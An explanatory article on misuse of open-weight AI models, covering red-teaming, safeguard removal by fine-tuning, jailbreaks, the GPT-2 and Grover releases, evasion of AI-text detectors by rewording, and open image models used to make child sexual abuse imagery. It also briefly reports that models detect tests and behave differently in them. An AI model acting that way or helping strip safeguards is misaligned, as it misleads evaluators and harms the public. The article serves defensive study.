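# Misuse of open-weight generative models, and how red-teaming shapes the defences

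## What open weights are and what red-teaming does

An open-weight model is a generative AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known open-weight language models. Publishing the weights lets hospitals, universities and small firms use a capable model that they could never have paid to train. Fraudsters and other people with harmful aims can also run the model unobserved and try to remove its built-in safeguards. Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's or the public's behalf, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Most red-teaming of an open-weight model has to happen before release, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

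### Weights, servers and open source

A language model uses arithmetic to predict how a text will continue. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts them little by little until the predictions fit the training data. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and a fairly short program to run it has the model. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data, changing the same numbers with a small fraction of the original computation.

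A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a host controls. Users send text and get text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that they cannot tell whether one model or several produced the answer, or what processing came before and after. With open weights, users can compute the model's full output, which is the probability it gives to every possible next piece of text.

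Developers have options between these two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists apps that give access to a model through one product, interfaces through which customers connect their own software, and interfaces that also let customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights. A developer can also widen access in stages. The Chinese company Z.AI first had vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights last, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release.

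Not every downloadable model is open source, though people often use the term that way. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024) requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the full training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something close to the original. Llama doesn't meet this definition because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and publishes code for running the model but not for training it. The distinction matters little for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and alter a model.

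### What the developer loses and others gain

Because a closed model runs on machines its company controls, the company can see the requests, search them for signs of misuse, check who its customers are and shut the accounts of those who break the rules. Someone who has a model's weights can run it on a home computer or a rented general-purpose cloud server, where the developer sees nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes a partial exception: firms that specialise in hosting open models know which model a customer is running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. The licence may still forbid harmful uses, but the developer will seldom learn of a breach.

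Releasing a model's weights also means the developer can no longer correct mistakes in every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month from the sharing site Hugging Face, which the company could not withdraw. A developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and a malicious user has good reason to keep the old one. Taking the file down can still slow a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025).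 Bengio and colleagues regard removal from the big hosting sites as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

The developer's loss of control also benefits users. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and send no patient data to an outside company. Programmers can fine-tune it for a language with few speakers without waiting for the developer to decide that the market is worth serving. Nobody has to repeat the training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing alone would have cost around $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 models at early-2024 prices. It would cost far more for today's leading models.

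Open weights let researchers keep studying the same model. Companies regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments done on them. With the weights, researchers can also trace the computations inside a model or study toxic speech without a filter suppressing it, and security teams can adapt a model to search their own software for vulnerabilities. But weights do not reveal the training data, and tracing a bias to its source usually requires that data as well. The largest models also run only on hardware that few individuals own.

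### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are part of the weights. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model, using examples and human ratings, until it declines dangerous requests, though much of the knowledge needed to answer them may remain in the weights. Data filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, from the training data so that the model never learns it.

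Other safeguards are separate from the model. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as harmful and harmless, can check the user's request before it reaches the main model, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. Either can stop the exchange.

A download of a model's weights includes only the safeguards built into them. External classifiers are separate programs that users can choose not to run. Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable, even when the developer publishes them alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them useful for guarding against accidents and unskilled users, and as ready-made components for companies that build products.

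Refusal training and gaps in the model's knowledge remain in the downloaded file, but anyone who has the file can tamper with it by changing the weights to remove safeguards or add abilities. The institute reports that a few dozen training examples and some minutes of computing can undo even fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering. Filtering the training data lasts longer, because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned, but a user can still supply the missing material in a prompt. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced team could get out of it after modification. The provider of a closed model can judge the system as it runs, with filters and monitoring in place.

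### How a classifier errs

A classifier typically gives each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and flags everything above a chosen threshold. Suppose a service receives 100,100 requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 of the harmless ones. The 10 harmful requests that get through are misses, and the 1,000 harmless requests it flags are false positives. The false positive rate is only 1%, but about eleven in twelve flags are wrong because harmless requests are so much more common. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.9, false positives fall to 100 but misses rise to 30. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors, and the operator has to decide which is worse.

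A miss rate measured on ordinary harmful requests also makes the classifier look more effective than it is, because an attacker who is refused can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time, and a real attacker also learns from each refusal. On a closed service, the operator can notice a run of refusals and close the account before the tenth attempt.

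### Marginal risk and uplift

Much of what a model can tell a criminal is already in libraries and on the web. The marginal risk of a release is therefore a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm here means the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a six-step procedure. The assessor names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences that exist without them. The assessor then gives evidence that open models add risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions made. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies could not show an added risk on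 their own, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

The risk an open model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. An open model that gives accurate facts about a pathogen adds little risk if a web search gives the same facts. If the baseline is a closed model, the added risk depends on how well that model's safeguards hold, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they hold well. The baseline also changes, because each release becomes part of what the next one is compared with. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases can add up, so that ten releases that each raise total risk by 5% over the one before would together raise it by 63%.

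Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, and it is the part of this that experimenters can measure most directly. They usually do so with a randomised trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure, some with a chatbot and the internet, others with the internet alone. Researchers often report the result as a ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one study in which 57 novices worked on computer-based biology tasks and their accuracy was 4.16 times as high with AI as without it.

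A ratio alone is a poor measure of harm. If 1,000 people attempt something and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, the model adds three successes on average. If it raises the chance from 10% to 40%, it adds 300, though the ratio is four in both cases. Uplift also differs between people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues for separate figures for separate groups: lone actors gain information but still lack practical skill, while states gain less in relative terms but can do more with a modest improvement. Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK institute has meant help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for how much one model version improves on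 another.

### The red-teaming cycle

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming from its military origins through cybersecurity to AI. A red-teaming exercise starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what resources and for what purpose. A lone scammer with a chatbot account calls for a different test from a state laboratory with its own computing cluster.

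The testers then play that attacker. Against a closed model, they may look for a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help it was trained to refuse. They also have to change the weights when testing an open-weight model, as a real attacker could. Some testers estimate the worst case by fine-tuning a model for harmful ability, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

Testers then measure how many attempts succeeded, how much effort they took, and how much real help the answers gave. After the developer redesigns the safeguards, the testers attack again, because a fix may block only the attacks already seen or may create a new weakness. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of the company's DALL-E image generators found a class of prompts that got sexually explicit images past the defences, and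 that OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. Developers can also turn such findings into automated tests for later versions.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several such rounds. The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain, and the researchers do not expect the rounds to guarantee safety. The rounds can continue for as long as a closed model is in service, but with open weights, only changes made before release are certain to reach every user.

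Developers have their own red teams and hire outsiders for expertise they lack. For example, OpenAI had scientists examine whether its o1 models could help develop biological experiment protocols. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models and safeguards. The public takes part through competitions and bounties, and Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red-teaming focuses on flaws in individual models and neglects the people, software and institutions around them, where much of the harm arises.

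### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack that others can repeat shows that the model can produce the harmful output, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it can't. If a model responds harmfully to a fraction p of test prompts, and each prompt is an independent trial, the chance that n prompts produce no harmful response is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is 5%. So 299 harmless responses are decent evidence against a harm rate of 1% or more, a figure that Kaur (2026) gives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the same test finds nothing 99.7% of the time, and the tester would need about 300,000 prompts for equal assurance. Missing such rare failures is tolerable for rude remarks, but much less so for help with a weapon, where one good answer may be all the attacker needs.

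Skilled attackers can get more evidence from fewer attempts if they succeed more often against unsafe models than safe ones. In an example of Kaur's, a team would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten. If one campaign by that team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team would instead break both kinds nine times in ten, a failure would give no evidence about whether the model is safe. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of a test's worth. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines when success rates measure safety, cites Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare for quantitative tests.

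The calculations also assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect tests and behave differently in them, and that results vary with the team's make-up, the number of rounds and the tools available. A failed attack is evidence about what one team could do with the time and access it had. Attackers who have the weights face no time limit and can attack the same unchanged file with methods discovered after testing ended.

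## GPT-2 and Grover: using a text generator to detect its own output

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a sentence or two into a page of coherent prose, but declined to publish the full model's 1.5 billion weights. The model had learned to predict the next word by training on eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and mass-produced spam and phishing messages.

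In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. A version with 355 million weights followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model came out on 5 November, under headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI began calling this process a "staged release" in May. In a staged release, a developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and pauses after each one to study how people use it.

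### What OpenAI learned between releases

OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger GPT-2 models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process, that many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

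A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for each. Fine-tuning also caused an existing detector to miss most of the generated text. But the detector almost never mislabelled human writing as machine-written, so a few flags could still expose a network of accounts. For example, a detector that caught only 2% of machine-written posts and wrongly flagged one human post in 10,000 would flag about 20 of 1,000 machine-written posts, but usually none of 1,000 human ones.

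OpenAI also watched forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. It found some talk of using GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical knowledge, and no sign that anyone was writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues concede that they could not observe states or sophisticated criminals. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, in *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of their own copy, made at Brown University.

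OpenAI concluded that there was minimal evidence of planned misuse and that staging mainly affects attackers of low or moderate skill. Nine months with little sign of misuse is weak evidence that staging worked, since nobody knows what attackers would have done with the full model in February. Developers still stage releases, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but the method depends on keeping the weights secret until they are released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

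### The objection that secrecy slowed the defenders

According to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), academics who worked on language models reacted mostly with hostility. The objection most relevant to defence came from the digital-rights group EFF. OpenAI had let a few journalists, but no outside researchers, use the full model, so researchers could not study the dangers OpenAI listed or look for remedies, while powerful attackers could rebuild the model themselves. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, which means keeping a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, because no vendor could issue a fix for convincing fake text.

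In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them, as happened with doctored photographs. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, defended the company by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

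OpenAI answered partly that delaying the release initially limited who could copy the model and gave others time to prepare. In May it also published about 250,000 text samples from each of several versions of the four models, including the two it was still withholding, so that anyone could train a detector on them.

### Grover, a generator built to simulate the attacker

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built the attacker's tool themselves. In their threat model, an adversary generates false news stories, and a verifier tries to tell them from real ones. The verifier has unlimited real news but few fakes from any one adversary, because a platform usually gets examples only by catching an account that posts them.

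A propagandist needs to control what a model writes, and GPT-2 allowed this only through the opening words. Grover treats an article as five fields: website, date, authors, headline and body. During training, the researchers hid some fields and had the model predict them from the rest, so Grover can write an article to fit a given headline in the style of a given website. Its largest version matched GPT-2 in size and design but was trained on 120 gigabytes of news. Paid raters gave propaganda from real websites an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewritten versions 2.42. They found its imitations of ordinary news less convincing than real articles.

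To make the detector, the researchers took a copy of Grover saved shortly before the end of training, so that it differed from the generator. They added a marker at the end of each article and a small layer that uses the model's internal state at that marker to classify the article as human-written or machine-written. They trained the detector on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on 8,000 others, half of them machine-written, so guessing would score 50%.

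The detector got about 92% right. The paper's summary gives 73% for the best existing alternative, though its detailed results for the largest generator are a little lower:

| Detector | Weights | Accuracy on text from the largest Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, middle | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions | 340 million | 68.0% |
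| FastText, a simple classifier based on word sequences | 11 million | 63.8% |

More than half of Grover's lead over GPT-2 comes from size. Grover's largest detector beat GPT-2's by 21.5 points, but the lead was 9.4 points when the two were the same size. Some of the remaining lead may come from Grover's training on news, since GPT-2 was trained on general web text. But BERT also had extra training on news and still did worse than Grover.

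### Why Grover recognised its own writing

Zellers and colleagues trace the advantage to two kinds of artefact. One arises because a language model learns only from human text but must continue its own text when it writes. Each slightly odd word makes the next more likely to be odd, so the article drifts from normal language as it gets longer.

Generators usually limit this drift by never choosing the least likely words, but this also leaves a trace, because people sometimes use those words. If each word a person writes has a 99% chance of being one the generator could choose, the chance that a 500-word article contains no excluded word is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A long article without a single one is therefore suspicious. To detect this, a model must identify the words to which the generator assigns low probability, and a copy of the generator is well suited to that. The researchers think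 BERT probably scored lower because it ranks words differently, but they did not prove this.

### The case for publishing Grover

In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for releasing the model. Grover could do little damage as it stood, because its articles were easy to detect and directing it took a lot of human labour. Secrecy would not stop a serious adversary, since training the largest version cost only about $35,000. Defenders also needed the weights, to study attacks and because Grover was the best detector of its own text. The team released the smaller versions publicly and shared the largest with more than 30 research groups that applied.

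The second and third reasons are in tension. Zellers expected a serious adversary to train a much larger model than Grover, but the detector performed poorly on text from generators larger than itself. The smallest Grover scored 71.3% on text from the largest, barely better than GPT-2 at 70.1%. The 92% accuracy also required thousands of samples from the adversary's own generator. With only a handful, accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing, and adding text from a weaker Grover raised it to about 78%. The weaker Grover served as a surrogate model, a stand-in for a system the defender cannot inspect. However, one result favoured publication, as the detector caught 96% of GPT-2's news stories after training only on Grover's articles.

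That autumn, OpenAI challenged the claim that a generator is the best detector of its own output. It fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that is not designed to generate text, to recognise GPT-2's output. RoBERTa detected about 95% of the full model's text and consistently beat a detector of the same size built from GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that a model that reads in both directions can be better at detection. If so, defenders needed samples of GPT-2's text more than its weights, and OpenAI could publish samples without releasing the generator. Defenders would still need the weights to prepare for fine-tuned versions. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's simpler detectors fell to 76% on text from a version of GPT-2 that the company had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

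Solaiman and colleagues agreed with the Grover team that releasing a generator helps defenders, but replied that it also enables misuse and that "defenses are not impenetrable". OpenAI thought even 95% accuracy was too low for a detector to work alone, and estimated that a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. On a platform with a million human posts a day, a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, and a 0.01% rate would flag 100.

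### Unfamiliar models and reworded text

Later work supports the observation that models detect their own output best. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports experiments in which BERT, RoBERTa and a third model each tried to detect text that one of the three had paraphrased. The measure was F1, which falls when a detector misses machine text or flags human text. The models scored between 80% and 86% on their own paraphrases and averaged 73% on those of the other models. A platform that does not know which model an attacker used should expect a score closer to 73%.

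OpenAI had trouble with this broader task too. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, it released a classifier meant to recognise text from many AI systems. It withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

Rewording is an even easier way to escape detection. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 642 published abstracts or write new ones, then ran the results through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Depending on the period, Pangram missed 14% to 19% of the machine-written texts and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. After commercial rewording software processed the same texts, both detectors missed at least 96%. The researchers did not check whether the reworded abstracts still made scientific sense, so a real cheat might have to accept worse prose.

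Rewording can also make human writing look artificial. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of human documents, then used software to paraphrase those documents. Three of the detectors then flagged between 14% and 20% of the paraphrased versions. These are errors only if a person's essay still counts as human writing after software has paraphrased it. Fine-tuning helps to some extent. In *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark for Central European languages, detectors fine-tuned for the task were the most resistant to paraphrasing.

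### How often detectors accuse human writers

Text from before ChatGPT gives the cleanest test of false positives, because almost none of it can be machine-written. Good detectors now rarely flag it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme, and it flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. It flagged international applicants no more often than Americans. Karr and colleagues found no false positives among 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. By the arithmetic for failed attacks, that result is good evidence against a rate above 1%, but it cannot establish the 0.01% that OpenAI had in mind.

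Recent writing is harder to judge because some of the authors had probably used AI. Pangram flagged 15% of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. When the researchers had a model polish an abstract without seeing the rest of the article, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. Those flags would be false positives at a university that permits such help and correct at one that forbids it. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds that even Pangram, which its makers trained to avoid false positives, has a high rate of them under some definitions of AI text.

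Detectors can perform much worse outside English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested freely downloadable detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages as AI-generated. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, caught only 15% of the AI text in a multilingual benchmark.

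Visokay and colleagues ran a version of Pangram on all 5.1 million pages in their sample, and Binoculars only on pages with English text. Both detectors are built on published generators. Binoculars uses two Falcon models, and this version of Pangram is a fine-tuned Llama. Open weights therefore helped defenders build detectors, as Zellers had hoped, though the detectors are no longer built from the attacker's own model.

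Known errors matter less when the aim is to estimate how much AI text there is. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share a of human ones, the true share of AI pages follows from the share it flags:

true share = (flagged share − a) / (s − a)

With s = 80%, a = 2% and 20% of pages flagged, the true share is about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page, and estimated that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Such corrections can't settle who wrote a particular page. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and nobody had reached a conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

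## Open image models and child sexual abuse imagery

In August 2022 the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture and runs on an ordinary gaming computer. By early 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove sexual images of children online, was tracking images that offenders had made with AI. No other misuse of open weights has left as much evidence. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

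### How one release became many private versions

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having it predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's words. It can combine things that appeared only in separate training pictures, such as an astronaut and a horse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) warns that a model that has learned what children look like and what sexual activity looks like can combine them too, unless something prevents it.

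Stability AI supplied a filter that blanked out finished pictures it classified as sexual. The filter was a separate program, so people running their own copy of the model could leave it out, and the model itself had not been trained to refuse requests. Users soon began fine-tuning the model, mostly to produce a painting style or a favourite character, but some wanted pornography and a few wanted abuse imagery. A fine-tuned version can be a small add-on file that works with the original weights, which makes it easy to share. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts examined one dark web forum and found 202 models on offer. Some reproduced the faces of identified abuse victims, so survivors can appear in new images years after their abuse ended.

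Offenders have reason to prefer a model on their own machine, because it works offline, with no moderator and no company keeping records. Analysts have seen members of dark web forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them to make abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models the "tool of choice" for these offenders, even though these models trail the best commercial systems by some months. But dark web forums attract people who care about anonymity, so their members' habits are weaker evidence about offenders who never visit such forums and use whatever app is at hand.

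### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The foundation made its first count in 2023, on a single dark web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts picked out the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal. They judged 2,562 realistic enough for UK law to treat them as photographs, and another 416 illegal although they did not look like photographs. Later counts cover everything the foundation found in the period:

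| Period | Where | Realistic AI images | Realistic AI videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | One dark web forum | 2,562 | Not counted |
| 2024 | All sources | About 7,030 | 13 |
| 2025 | All sources | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | All sources | 6,310 | Not given |

The 2024 image figure is an inference. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the foundation put the 2025 total at 8,029 images and videos, 14% more than the year before, which implies about 7,040 items in 2024. Still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to more than 3,000. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the foundation found more images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

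The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts AI-generated images at about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation recorded in 2025. Some creators make large sets showing the same child, so one big collection can change the annual figure, and a fall in the count does not necessarily mean that offenders made fewer images.

Analysts produce the counts by deciding whether each item is illegal and whether AI made it. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), they label an item as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, and they also rely on what victims tell them. Many AI images used to be recognisable by their airbrushed look, but in 2025 analysts began to see poorly lit, grainy ones that resembled ordinary snapshots. Sometimes they can tell that an image is AI-generated only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never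 happened. A convincing image of an unknown child may be counted as a photograph, so better models could make the official count of AI images less complete.

The foundation also counts reports, each of which may cover many images, and these figures need even more care. It recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But the foundation had earlier given a higher figure, 199, for just the first ten months of 2024, so the two series must follow different rules. Children also report such images themselves. In the first half of 2026, British children sent 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may come from ordinary image editing, according to CADE's *Reports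 of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

These counts exclude images that stay on an offender's computer or move through encrypted channels, and they don't record which model made an image. They show that the harm is real and that people are producing a lot of this material, but not how much of it would exist if no developer had released its model weights.

### Abuse images in the training data

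Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned web images. The German non-profit LAION had assembled the list with software, and it was too large for a person to look through. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel used LAION's safety scores to pick out suspicious entries, then had specialist services compare the images with records of known abuse material so that he could search without viewing them himself.

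Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered the suspected total an undercount because many links had stopped working and no list of known abuse images is complete. He thought such a small share probably mattered less than Stable Diffusion's ability to combine children with adult sexual content, but repeated copies of the same picture could have reinforced the likeness of a particular victim.

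LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links with the help of lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. This protected people who trained models later but did not change the models already in circulation. Thiel had also urged websites to stop distributing models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version most popular for fine-tuning, unless those models had added safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from the sharing site Hugging Face that same August, but by then many users had their own copies.

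### Changing the data or the model

Even if a developer removes every abuse image from the training data, the model can still combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. Thiel therefore recommended keeping images of children out of any model trained on sexual content. Stability AI had instead filtered most sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the results and kept using the older version, which they could do because they had its weights.

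Filtering billions of pictures is also error-prone. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. Filtering has had some success in keeping specialised scientific knowledge out of language models. An image offender has less to restore, and can use fine-tuning to put back the visual material that the developer took out.

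Another approach is to erase a concept from a finished model. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, did this by retraining the model's response to particular words. At each step of making a picture, the original model predicts the noise twice, once with the unwanted concept in the description and once with no description at all. The edited model learns to aim for:

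new prediction = neutral prediction − η × (concept prediction − neutral prediction)

The number η sets how strongly the edit pushes the picture away from the concept. If η is zero, the model behaves as though the user had not mentioned the concept. The method needs no new training pictures, which is an advantage when those pictures would be illegal. However, it may break the connection between a word and an image without removing the model's ability to draw the image, and researchers have since recovered supposedly erased concepts from such models. Further training can also undo the edit, as it can undo refusal training.

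Removing harmful models from hosting sites mainly hinders casual users, and small add-on files are especially easy to trade privately. A new UK offence goes further by criminalising making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse imagery. It carries a maximum sentence of five years, but police still have to find the files to enforce it.

### Finding the images

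Other defences detect the pictures themselves, whatever model made them. In fingerprint matching, also called hash matching, an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, and software reduces it to a short code that is added to a list. Resized or recompressed copies get almost the same code. Websites compute the code of each uploaded picture and block the upload if it is close enough to one on the list. They need only the codes, so they never have to hold the illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation adds realistic AI images to the same list as photographs and keeps a separate list for cartoons and other non-photographic material.

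Matching images against a list of known abuse images works well for those that people share repeatedly. It cannot detect a newly generated image, because no analyst has seen it yet. An offender with a private model can make new images faster than analysts can add existing ones to the list.

For new images, a site needs a classifier that estimates whether a picture shows child sexual abuse. On a platform that receives 10 million images a day, 100 of them illegal, even a 0.1% false positive rate would mean about 10,000 wrong flags. Some of those would be family photographs, and automatically reporting them to the police could do serious harm, so trained people must check the flags. Building the classifier is also difficult because its developers need access to illegal images that few organisations may lawfully hold.

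Britain is extending both methods. The online safety regulator, Ofcom, finalised rules in November 2026 that require fingerprint matching on more sites, including pornography services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Large platforms will also have to look for abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that this duty covers only content users share publicly, and that the rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom says it has no power to make companies scan people's own devices, where offenders run open models.

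### When the test itself is a crime

Testers who get an image model to produce child sexual abuse imagery have made an illegal image, whereas a red team can usually put a language model's dangerous answer in a report. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that British testers risked committing an offence even if they produced such an image by accident. In an explanatory paper for UK Parliament, the government acknowledged that without tests, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked.

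Testers can use lawful substitutes, such as searching the training data for fingerprints of known abuse images or checking whether a model can produce adult nudity. A model that can't is probably safer, but if a model can, its developer learns little about how well its safeguards against sexual images of children work. These substitutes are even less informative for open-weight models, because a realistic test would also have to modify the model as an offender would.

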